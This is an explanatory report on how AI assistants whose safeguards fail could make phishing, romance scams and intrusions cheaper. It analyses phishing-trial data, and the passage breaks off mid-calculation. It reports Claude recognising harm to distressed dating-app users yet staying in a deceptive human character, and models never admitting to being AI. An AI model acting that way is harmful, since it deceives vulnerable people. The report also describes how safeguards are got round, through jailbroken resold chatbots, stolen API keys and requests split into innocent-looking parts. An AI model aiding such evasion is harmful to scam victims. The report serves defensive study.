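# How AI assistants without safeguards could make cyber-attacks and automated scams cheaper and more convincing

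## How scams and intrusions were automated before AI assistants

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Many assistants can also use tools, for instance to search the web or run code. The companies that provide them try to stop misuse by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering what users send and what the model returns, watching accounts and banning offenders. Any such measure is a safeguard. An assistant is unguarded against a given misuse when no safeguard against it works, because nobody built one, somebody removed it or a user got round it.

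Security researchers use the term social engineering for attacks that manipulate a person rather than a machine. One form is phishing, in which the attacker sends deceptive messages to get the recipient to click a link, reveal a secret such as a password, or pay. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient, for example by mentioning a colleague or a conference the person has just attended. In romance-baiting, the scammer builds affection over weeks of chat and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

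An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system. The attacker scouts the target, then gets in, often with a stolen password or through a software flaw. The attacker then moves from the first account or machine to others that give more access, looking for anything valuable. The intrusion ends with the attacker stealing data, diverting a payment, or locking files and demanding money for their release (ransomware). Phishing is a common way in. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) describes intrusions that began with an employee clicking what looked like a routine sign-in request and ended in rerouted invoices, locked networks and interrupted patient care.

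Criminals automated large parts of scams and intrusions long before AI assistants existed. How much an assistant without safeguards helps them depends on what the older methods could and could not do.

### Bulk email and phishing kits

Bulk email is the simplest case. The sender writes one text, perhaps with a blank for the recipient's name, and a program sends it to every address on a list. Once the system is set up, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). But everybody gets the same message, so it fits few recipients well, and the people who write spam filters soon notice a text that lands in millions of inboxes.

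Scammers also need a website to send their victims to, and phishing kits supply one. A kit is a ready-made package of fake web pages, copied from a bank, a delivery firm or an email provider, with code that passes on whatever visitors type. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 186 targeted banks, including 22 that imitated Bank of America. The kits' main components were very similar and sometimes identical, and more than a fifth of the kits had no way to hide from security scanners. The kits were crude, but they worked. For 101 days, the study monitored channels through which some of them sent stolen data to the kits' owners, and found 370 payment cards and 425 one-time login codes.

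Criminals can rent this machinery too. One rental service, which police shut down in April 2024, charged an average of $249 a month and offered more than 170 fake websites, The Record reported. Europol's *Organised crime online* says the service had over 10,000 customers, who used 40,000 web domains for phishing. A bigger service, which Microsoft and Europol disrupted in March 2026, had by mid-2025 accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. It could capture the extra login codes that many accounts now require, so customers could get past that protection without knowing how to defeat it themselves. Microsoft links the service to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023, a small number given that it was behind tens of millions of emails a month.

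Phishing kits had already done much to make phishing possible for people without technical skill, which complicates the claim that AI makes it possible. But someone still had to choose whom to write to and find the words that would persuade that person to visit the fake page.

### Recorded calls and scripted chat

Robocalls, like bulk email, let a sender reach many people automatically. They are calls that an automatic dialler places, or that play a recorded or artificial voice, and some are legitimate, such as a school's notice that it is closed for snow. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans received an average of 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the highest figure since 2019. It also cites $1.1 billion in phone fraud losses that Americans reported that year, though this total includes losses to calls that a person dialled and spoke.

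The recording in a scam robocall usually only opens the conversation. In *Diving into Robocall Content with SnorCall*, Prasad and Reaves (2023) analysed more than 232,000 robocalls, including political messages and sales pitches as well as scams, collected on phone lines set up for the purpose. Nearly half gave a number to ring back, and in four of the five categories of call they examined, the most common instruction was to press a digit. In the scam calls, either step was typically meant to get the target talking to a live member of staff. Calls impersonating the US Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions and disability benefits, dropped substantially when countries went into lockdown in March 2020, and again over the Christmas and New Year break in 2021. These drops are circumstantial evidence that the scams relied on human staff, because they would be hard to explain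 if the calls had been fully automated.

Chatbots looked like a way to automate conversation. In December 2007 the Australian security firm PC Tools warned of a Russian program that flirted with people in chat rooms and on dating sites to collect their personal details (InformationWeek, *Beware of 'Flirting Robots'*, 2007). According to the NZ Herald, its sellers advertised that it could chat up ten women at once and get their phone numbers, but denied that they intended it for identity fraud. No measurement backs up the advertised abilities. A scripted chatbot relies on prepared lines, so it has few useful replies when the other person says something its author did not foresee.

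*Honeybot, Your Man in the Middle for Automated Social Engineering* (Lauinger, Pankakoski and colleagues, 2010) describes a program meant to converse convincingly enough that people would follow its links. The program placed itself between two human users, relayed their messages to each other and inserted its own links. In the best result, recipients clicked on 76.1% of the links, though this figure counts clicks, not stolen passwords or money. The technology of the time could not produce the convincing conversation itself, so the program relied on two people who did not know they were helping. In the slides for their talk, Lauinger and colleagues set out the alternatives they had hoped to avoid: a spam program that scales well but that users easily recognise, or a person chatting who is hard to detect but cannot hold many conversations at once.

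### Scanning for known flaws

Computers are easier to attack in bulk than people are, because scanning programs and worms don't have to persuade anyone. A scanning program can test enormous numbers of machines on the internet for a publicly known flaw that some owners have not fixed. A worm copies itself from each machine it infects to the next.

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) that access to accounts and computers is cheap but turning it into money is hard. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a thousand stolen bank passwords also needs accomplices to receive the money and send it on by an irreversible route. Each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers. Criminals who sold access to infected computers got roughly $100 to $180 per thousand machines in rich countries. A network of hijacked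 computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

Part of this is now out of date. Herley mentioned ransomware only as another possibility, which worked best on people with poor backups, whereas Microsoft in 2026 lists it among the usual consequences of a stolen login. But a scanner still tests only for the flaws its author programmed it to find. A person had to work out what kind of organisation ran a vulnerable machine and what that organisation had that was worth stealing.

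### Reach against tailoring

Herley put the common difficulty in terms of how costs grow. Let C(N) be the cost of attacking N people. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of people adds very little to the bill:

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

Bulk phishing and worms meet this condition, but spear phishing does not, because its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets, C(N) ∝ N. If it takes an hour to research and write to one person, a thousand people take a thousand hours. Herley's rule of thumb is that an attack does not scale if it requires effort for each target or cannot be fully automated. By that test, most known types of attack do not scale, though the few that do are the ones people see every day.

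Attackers therefore had to choose between methods that *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) describes as "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective". Many scams combined the two, using mass mailings to find targets and human labour to work on those who replied. The best-known example is the old email about a fortune stuck in West Africa. Of the scam emails in one online catalogue, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country, although the story was by then a joke. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that the absurd story helped scammers choose their targets. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to hours of correspondence, so scammers lose money on people who play along and then see through the scam.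 An absurd story puts those people off at the start, and those who still answer are the most likely to pay. Herley based this explanation on a model of scammers' costs, not on scammers' own accounts, but it accounts well for their use of such a widely recognised story. It also implies that some of the crudeness of mass scams came from the price of labour and had little to do with how well scammers could write.

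Romance-baiting is an extreme case because nearly all of it is conversation. Police raids give some idea of how many people do this work. In December 2024, Nigeria's financial crimes agency arrested 792 people in a single operation on suspicion of romance scams and cryptocurrency investment fraud, according to Altwlkany and colleagues.

Ordinary people were partly protected because targeting them individually wasn't worth a criminal's time. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, asked why only a small fraction of the nearly two billion people online came to harm each year, even though many neglected basic precautions. Part of his explanation was that an attacker who spends effort on each victim has to go after people of visibly high value, who are rare. Everyone else faced only mass-produced attacks. A year later, *Automating social engineering*, a paper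 for the security journal Virus Bulletin, likewise judged that having people research each target cost far more than it brought in. But it predicted that complex targeted attacks could soon run automatically at very little cost, because social networks held so much personal detail and software was getting better at handling language.

### The 2016 Twitter experiment

In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (2016), Seymour and Tully, two data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, tried to combine the reach of mass phishing with the success rate of spear phishing. Existing toolkits could produce the fake page or the infected file, but users had to write the message themselves. An earlier program wrote its own emails to scammers but got two responses from 41 attempts, because its English did not read like a person's. Seymour and Tully got round this problem by using Twitter,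 where posts were limited to 140 characters and readers were used to broken grammar, so a machine had less room to make mistakes and its mistakes stood out less.

Their program grouped Twitter users by how active and prominent they were, then picked those who seemed likely to respond or especially valuable as targets. It took a topic from each target's recent posts and used a neural network to write a short post about it. The network generated the text word by word, keeping track of what came earlier in the sentence. The program then addressed the post to the target, added a link to a harmless page, and sent it at an hour when that person was usually online.

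*Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) gave a fuller account of the results. Seymour and Tully sent 90 posts to people who had used a particular hashtag, waited two days, and measured the click rate, the share of recipients who opened the link. Every link had at least one visit, but this didn't show that every recipient had clicked, because automated systems, including those of social networks, also open links to check them. Seymour and Tully were confident that 30% of recipients had clicked, because those visits came through Twitter's own site or app. Visits for a further 36% came from countries where such checking systems were unlikely to be running. They therefore reported a click rate of between 30% and 66%, or 27 to 59 people.

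They also compared the program with one person over two hours. The person sent ready-written messages to a particular group of users and reached 129 of them, with at most 49 clicks. The program reached 819 people and got at most 275 clicks. The paper concludes that the program outperformed the person. It got more than five times as many clicks in total, but slightly fewer per message, with about 34 for every hundred targets against the person's 38. Its advantage was speed, and it would have been faster still if Twitter had not limited how often a program could post.

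The experiment is often more impressive in summary than in detail. The sample was small, at ninety posts, and the click rate was reported as a wide range, from 30% to 66%. Seymour and Tully compared this with click rates of 5% to 14% in earlier mass email campaigns, but those campaigns used a different medium, at a time when many Twitter users had never considered that a post might be phishing. The program also selected people who looked susceptible and timed its posts to suit them. Without a matching group who received untailored posts, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the tailoring. The race did not compare machine tailoring with careful human spear phishing, because the human opponent was not writing individual messages. The program also ran without its timing feature in the race, and removing that feature drastically lowered its click rate. Its tailoring consisted of only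 a topic word and a few phrases around it. The program did not write a plausible letter from a colleague or hold a conversation with anyone who answered.

Even so, the experiment showed that a machine could do some of the tailoring, years before anyone could ask an AI assistant to do it. Computerworld reported that the pair, both doctoral students at the time, took about two months to write the program. They released it publicly with a deliberate defect to hinder misuse, and offered to remove the defect for security researchers whose identity they had checked.

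Today's assistants have few of that program's limits. They can write fluently at any length, look up the recipient and answer replies. They could therefore weaken the old trade-off, because they take over the reading, writing and replying that used to take human time. Heiding and colleagues go furthest, claiming that full automation brings the cost of tailored phishing down to that of mass mailing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less complete change. In its large trial at a university, AI-tailored emails drew more clicks than generic ones but fewer than emails that people had tailored by hand. How much of this ability reaches criminals depends on safeguards, which are meant to let an assistant write a thousand individual letters for a charity but refuse to do the same for a fraudster.

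## How an assistant comes to be without safeguards

Most safeguards on a commercial assistant work only because the provider runs the model on its own computers. Training to refuse is the exception, since it is part of the model and is copied with it. Criminals get round these measures by running a model that no provider monitors, paying someone who has already dealt with the safeguards, using another customer's access, or making a request look harmless. Researchers and companies have documented all of these routes, but they know much less about how common each one is, because most of the evidence comes from providers, who see only their own services.

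### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Its developer may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but a user can undo that training by changing the parameters. When the model runs privately, no provider reads the requests or can stop the user by closing an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a developer who used Claude, the company's assistant, to build a phone-monitoring platform for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the developer, but the finished platform kept working because it used a model installed on the customer's own premises.

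Private use leaves no record with a provider, so companies cannot count it in their investigations. Interviews with people inside scam operations suggest that many criminals don't use it. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers. From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI, and all 34 people asked about it said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They also reported strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the 34 are not a representative sample of scammers. But their accounts show that large criminal operations have found a mainstream assistant good enough for everyday use, even with its safeguards.

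Quality is another reason to prefer a commercial model, though a weaker one than it used to be. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and, as of December 2026, are some months behind the strongest commercial models. This gap makes little difference to someone who wants a convincing email, because today's best open-weight models are more capable than the leading models of 2025, which could already write phishing emails that people clicked on. The gap probably matters more when an AI agent, an assistant set up to pursue a goal over many steps, attempts a computer intrusion, because it can fail at any step.

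Anthropic says that some Chinese developers are catching up partly by training their models on Claude's answers without permission, which it calls illicit distillation. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. It warns that a model trained this way does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the warning is plausible because answers to ordinary coding and reasoning questions can teach a model skills without teaching it what to refuse. The developer can still add its own safeguards.

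### Criminal chatbots and what lay behind them

Some sellers offer access to a model to criminals who don't want to set one up themselves. The best-known product is WormGPT. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), written for the security company Cato Networks, traces its history. WormGPT's creator announced it on a hacking forum in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, and put it on sale that June. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000. WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a small open model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs published the name of the man behind it, and the sellers closed the service the same day, complaining of too much media attention.

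Competitors such as FraudGPT had already appeared, and after the original WormGPT was gone, two sellers on another forum advertised new chatbots under the same name, one in October 2024 and one in February 2025. Simonovich got access to both. Each wrote a phishing email and a program for collecting passwords when asked, so they did lack safeguards, as advertised. He concluded that the sellers had not trained their own models. One chatbot was Grok, the commercial assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with added instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

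Simonovich identified the models mainly by getting the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions and describe themselves. This is imperfect evidence, because language models often give wrong answers about their own identity. The evidence for Mixtral is the stronger of the two, because that chatbot's instructions named the model and its answers included technical details that matched Mixtral's design.

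The sellers of Xanthorox, a similar product, advertised it as a custom, privately hosted AI for writing malicious software and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reports that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini. Google disabled the accounts it could link to the service. Google also found that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones instead.

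These products are therefore less powerful than their names suggest. A buyer gets roughly the abilities of the underlying model, and pays mostly for convenience and for someone else's work in getting round the safeguards. The underlying model also affects how easily anyone can stop the service. If a chatbot depends on a company's commercial model, the company can cut it off once it notices the misuse, but Mistral cannot recall a copy of Mixtral that somebody has already downloaded.

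It is unclear how many people use these chatbots. The Telegram channel for the Mixtral version had about 7,500 members, but members may not have paid for a subscription, and some members of such channels are researchers and journalists.

### Stolen and resold access

Software that uses a commercial model identifies itself with a key, a secret code tied to a customer's account. The provider bills that customer for whatever anyone does with the key. This has created a trade in stolen keys and logged-in accounts. Anthropic reports that thieves sell them to brokers, who supply fraudulent resellers. The resellers replace each stolen key when its allowance runs out.

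A stolen API key lets an attacker run expensive AI work at the victim's expense. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, so a stolen key alone does not remove every safeguard. It does make monitoring and banning less effective. The provider's records link the activity to the key's legitimate owner, who has to deal with the damage, and an attacker who loses one key can move to another.

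Anthropic's cases show that attackers can keep using stolen keys for weeks. In spring 2026 a French-speaking political activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic counted. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group, which had previously broken into hotel-booking platforms, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed. Anthropic says that the stolen keys in these cases came from its customers and that the attackers never broke into its own systems.

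Buyers in this market also risk being defrauded. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it called discounted access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and used its software to steal their real Claude logins for resale.

Google has seen the same demand for access that is hard to trace. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes criminals and state-backed groups pooling accounts, sending requests through intermediaries and registering new accounts in bulk, partly to exploit free trials. Google regards this as a move from experimenting with AI to using it on an industrial scale. Neither company says how large the trade is or what share of misuse depends on it, and Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable rather than typical.

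### Requests that hide their purpose

An attacker with an ordinary account can also hide the purpose of a request, or split a job into parts that each look harmless. Anthropic describes a person in Iran who used free accounts to develop malware and fake login pages aimed at other people in the country. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over several sessions. The user ended up with several tools, including a program that could record keystrokes and take screenshots.

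Anthropic does not give a refusal rate for the divided requests, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the drop was. It found that the person used Claude to build and test these tools, not to run live attacks. Still, the case shows why a high refusal rate for open requests can be misleading, since those refusals prevent little if the same person can get the same result by splitting the request into parts.

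OpenAI described a similar pattern a year earlier in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It said its models consistently refused plainly malicious requests, so attackers asked for things that could equally be innocent, such as a translation, a change to some code or a website. One Russian-speaking developer obtained separate pieces of code and, OpenAI thinks, assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI had acted against more than 40 networks since February 2024, a total that covers propaganda as well as crime. It says that such ambiguous requests made up a "meaningful share" of the activity, but gives no figure.

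The scammers among them needed even less disguise, because OpenAI found that they mostly wanted translations, messages and social media posts. Some pasted in their targets' messages and asked ChatGPT to reply as an invented investment expert. A novelist or a legitimate marketing firm might make very similar requests, so blocking them all would make an assistant far less useful to honest customers. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in an account's behaviour over time and tries not to judge requests in isolation.

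A user whose request is refused may simply take it to another company's model. OpenAI noticed that the groups it banned were increasingly using several models. Anthropic describes a service for biologists, unconnected with cybercrime, that used a rival's model for requests Claude would refuse. Criminals can switch between models by hand, so the differences between providers matter.

### The Reuters test

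In 2025 Reuters and Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested whether six mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) would write scam emails aimed at older people. Most refused at first, but all six eventually wrote phishing emails, according to Frank on Fraud's *Most AI Chatbot's Will Help Scammers Defraud Victims*. The team then sent nine of the several dozen emails it had collected to 108 older volunteers in the United States. None of the nine came from Gemini because Heiding had limited this part of the test to five chatbots, according to International Finance.

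Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reported that about 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link. According to Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, the volunteers came from a retirement community and a computer club in California and had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each of the 108 volunteers received one to three messages. Twelve people clicked, which is 12 clicks from 268 emails, or 4.5%. One of them was an 85-year-old retired doctor who had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment.

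Meta AI's emails drew eight clicks from 91 messages, Grok's drew three from 83 and Claude's drew one from 22, while those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. These numbers are too small to rank the chatbots, and Carrier Management (2025), which carried the Reuters report, notes that the study was not designed to compare their power to deceive. The study also did not include emails written by people, so it cannot show whether AI made the messages more persuasive. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. Clicking is only the first step in a scam, and nobody in the study had the chance to hand over money or a password.

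The study is more informative about refusals. Heiding and Lermen gave each of six models 40 requests, ten in each of four categories ranging from openly malicious to disguised. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four (DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) each complied at least 70% of the time in one or more categories. Because a determined scammer can keep asking, even a much lower compliance rate would offer limited protection.

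Some of these failures are more serious than others. In one category, the requests did not mention a crime, so an assistant could fail by writing something that an honest person might also want. Another AI model marked the replies, and it counted an email as a failure even if it came with a warning that it was for educational purposes. In a clearer case, Meta AI raised no objection to writing one of the emails that went to the volunteers, although the stated aim of the request was to cheat people out of money.

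Heiding and Lermen describe their results as a snapshot, and newer models have since replaced all six. Anthropic's figure of nine refusals in ten is more recent, but it comes from a single user with different aims and doesn't cover other companies' models. Somebody would have to give the same requests to the models of 2026 to find out whether mainstream assistants have improved. Even if they have, anyone can still run the 2025 versions of two of the six, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, because they are open-weight.

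### When every message looks innocent

Romance-baiting is especially hard for an assistant to refuse because the conversation is friendly. The scammer asks about the victim's day, remembers the answer and offers sympathy. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, junior workers built up trust and then passed the victim to senior staff, who handled the fake investment. An assistant that did the junior workers' job might never write a message about money.

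Gressel and colleagues tested whether three filters that Google, Meta and OpenAI offer to software developers could spot such conversations. They used an AI model to write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days and ending before any request for money. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. The filters checked each dialogue message by message, and a single alert flagged the whole dialogue. For comparison, they ran the same test on tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats.

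| Conversations flagged | Meta's filter | OpenAI's filter | Google's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Gressel and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.0% for romance-baiting because they judged every alert to be a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for instance, had classed affectionate teasing as harassment. That filter flagged 47 of the 250 scams and only one in 250 ordinary chats, but the comparison is unfair because a week-long conversation offers many more chances for a false alert than a short one. A fair comparison would be with honest couples flirting for just as long. An alert about harassment also gives an investigator no reason to suspect fraud.

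The results for tax scams show that Meta's filter could recognise fraud from obvious signs such as threats and urgent demands for payment. The other two products mainly detect abusive language, so it is less surprising that they failed on every kind of scam. The test did not cover providers' monitoring of their own services, where they can compare many conversations from the same account. Its dialogues were artificial because the researchers could not ethically send real victims' messages to outside companies. The zero result therefore applies to filters that read one message at a time, during the stages of the scam before anyone mentions an investment.

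A model could also protect people by disclosing that it is an AI when they ask. Gressel and colleagues tested this by instructing models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to play a human character, then asking each model five direct questions, twenty times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the character was an AI. Users of games and interactive fiction also want a model to stay in character, so the instruction does not reveal a criminal purpose. The harm depends on whether the person talking to the model knows that the character is fictional, which the model may be unable to determine.

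A case from April 2026 shows the same problem outside the laboratory. A Chinese company used Claude to play thousands of invented people on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 users talked to these characters in two weeks, and they had to pay to keep the conversations going. Anthropic found that the company's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that neither the deception nor the charges could be seen from within any conversation. But in a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway.

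## Tailored phishing messages and how often people click

An AI assistant can help a scammer write more convincing phishing emails. It writes fluently in many languages, so the scammer doesn't need to know the recipient's. It can also search the web for facts about the recipient, such as a job title or a recent project, and use them to pick a sender and topic the recipient will find plausible. A chemist, for example, might get an email that appears to come from a chemistry conference.

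Several teams have sent such emails to real people, with harmless links, and counted the clicks. Click rates ranged from about 2% to more than 50%, largely because the experiments differed in who received the emails and what the recipients expected. Comparing rates within one experiment is therefore more useful than looking at any single rate.

### The trial at a German university

Czybik and colleagues ran the largest trial of AI-tailored emails as part of staff phishing training at the Technical University of Braunschweig. They started with only the email addresses of 7,741 employees, and a web search found public information connected with 4,010 of them. For most of these people, an automated system summarised the information in a short profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones, and wrote an email with a link. The topics were mostly academic, such as conference invitations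 and proposals to collaborate.

The system ran on small open-weight models because the university's privacy rules ruled out online services, which an attacker who wanted secrecy might also avoid. For comparison, a senior researcher who knew phishing well wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, either a password notice that people had adapted from the university's earlier training or a staff survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

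A week before the first emails went out, the university told all staff that a phishing exercise was coming, gave them training material and asked them to delete anything suspicious. It also let the emails past its spam filter, so the trial measured only how people reacted to emails that reached them.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
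| Tailored by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for AI-tailored emails, which they calculated by dividing the 330 clicks by the 3,310 emails they sent. For the other three types, they divided by the number of emails delivered. The table uses delivered emails for all four types, which slightly raises the click rate for AI-tailored emails.

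The generic email from GPT-4o did about as well as the one written by people, so fluent writing by itself brought no clear benefit. But those people wrote competently in a language they knew, so the trial doesn't show how much an assistant would help scammers who write the victim's language badly. Those scammers probably have the most to gain.

### Comparing similar people

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by AI "almost triples" the click rate, and they give the factor as 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, gives it as 2.4. The lower figure compares the 10.0% click rate for AI-tailored emails with 4.1% for the generic email written by people. The 2.74 figure matches the data only if the AI-tailored emails are grouped with the hand-tailored ones, which people clicked much more often.

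A larger problem with both figures is that the AI-tailored and generic emails went to different kinds of people. Every AI-tailored email went to someone with public information online, but about 86% of the people assigned a generic email had none. Among recipients of generic emails, 3.6% of people without public information clicked, compared with 5.9% of those with it. Some people without public information may rarely have used their university accounts, and a smaller share of the emails sent to them arrived. Part of the gap between 10% and 4% therefore comes from who received the emails.

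The trial included a fairer comparison. Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of the profile the system wrote about them, then picked 200 at random from each group to receive a generic email instead. The next table combines the results for the two generic emails, using the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Length of profile | Clicks on AI-tailored emails | Clicks on generic emails |
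|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |

Among similar people, AI tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 (10.4 ÷ 5.9). Because the generic group had only 32 clicks, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5. The result also depends on which generic email is used for comparison. The tailored emails got 2.1 times the click rate of the password notice but only 1.5 times that of the survey invitation, and this smaller difference could be due to chance.

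Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the messages also differed in topic. Academics may be more interested in a conference invitation than in a password notice, whether or not the invitation mentions their research. Sending everybody the same well-chosen invitation might have achieved some of the gain.

BIFOLD suggests that the true effect is larger than the trial found, because the models were weak and the staff had been trained and knew an exercise was coming. Better models might well widen the gap between tailored and generic emails. But the training and the warning probably reduced clicks on both kinds of email. Without them, more people would have clicked on each kind, but the ratio between the two click rates might have stayed the same.

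The researcher's hand-tailored emails drew clicks more than twice as often as the AI's, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 24 clicks from 99 emails, the plausible range for the hand-tailored rate is about 17% to 34%, well above 10%. But one person wrote all of them, so the result may partly reflect that researcher's skill.

### Why long profiles led to fewer clicks

People with long profiles, about whom the system knew most, clicked on tailored emails only half as often as the others. Tailoring made almost no difference to how often this group clicked. They do not seem to have been more careful in general, because they clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, although ten clicks are too few to be sure.

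Czybik and colleagues think the models handled large amounts of information badly. A model with only a few facts about someone repeated them in a short, specific email, but with many facts it paraphrased and generalised, so the email kept fewer concrete details. To check this, they measured how much of the wording carried over from the web pages to the profile and from the profile to the email. Long profiles scored lowest on every measure.

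The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Long profiles differed much more from the web pages in their wording than shorter ones did, which suggests that details could have been lost or distorted at that stage. But a typical email reused a similar share of the profile's words at every length, 17% for long profiles and 18% for short and medium ones. Since 17% of a long text is usually more words than 18% of a short one, the emails based on long profiles may have contained more personal material.

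That material may have been wrong or unsuitable. Czybik and colleagues consider profile quality the main weakness of their system, which sometimes mixed up people with similar names. The recipients may also have differed in ways that generic emails didn't reveal. Academics with a large public presence, for instance, may be used to ignoring invitations from conferences they have never heard of.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to personal details in phishing emails. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their name, workplace, job title and duties, the first name of a colleague, and a project the two had worked on. GPT-4o then wrote up to eight emails for each participant. The least tailored emails mentioned only the workplace, and the most tailored could use all of these details. The participants knew that the emails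 were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

On average, each of the three steps up in detail raised by 28% the odds that a participant would choose to open the link, which roughly doubles the odds from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per step. Participants wrote that details matching their real work made an email more believable, but that details that were wrong, vague or out of place in that kind of email made them suspicious.

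This may explain why extra information helped in the survey but not in Braunschweig. The survey participants supplied a few accurate facts about themselves, whereas the Braunschweig system had to identify which facts on a web page were about the right person and which of those mattered. If so, short profiles could lose their advantage with models that are better at selecting relevant facts. The comparison is only suggestive, because the survey by Francia and colleagues recorded what people said they would do, and people may behave differently when dealing with a full inbox.

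### A smaller study with a different result

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, found no gap between AI and human experts. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Volunteers gave their university and field of work when they signed up. The researchers told them to expect "targeted marketing emails" and revealed only afterwards that the study was about phishing.

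The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups of about 25. The control group received an ordinary spam message that the researchers had toned down, and 12% clicked. An email written by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote on its own. When the researchers could correct the AI system's emails before sending them, 56% clicked. The corrections made little difference, probably because most were small, such as changing a word or two.

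The system used GPT-4o to search for information and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails. Both were leading models in 2024. Its profiles were accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases, and described the wrong person in 4%. The volunteers had made the profiling easier by naming their university and field.

Groups this small leave a lot of room for chance. If p is the click rate and n the number of people in the group, the standard error is roughly

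√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.54 × 0.46 / 25) ≈ 0.10

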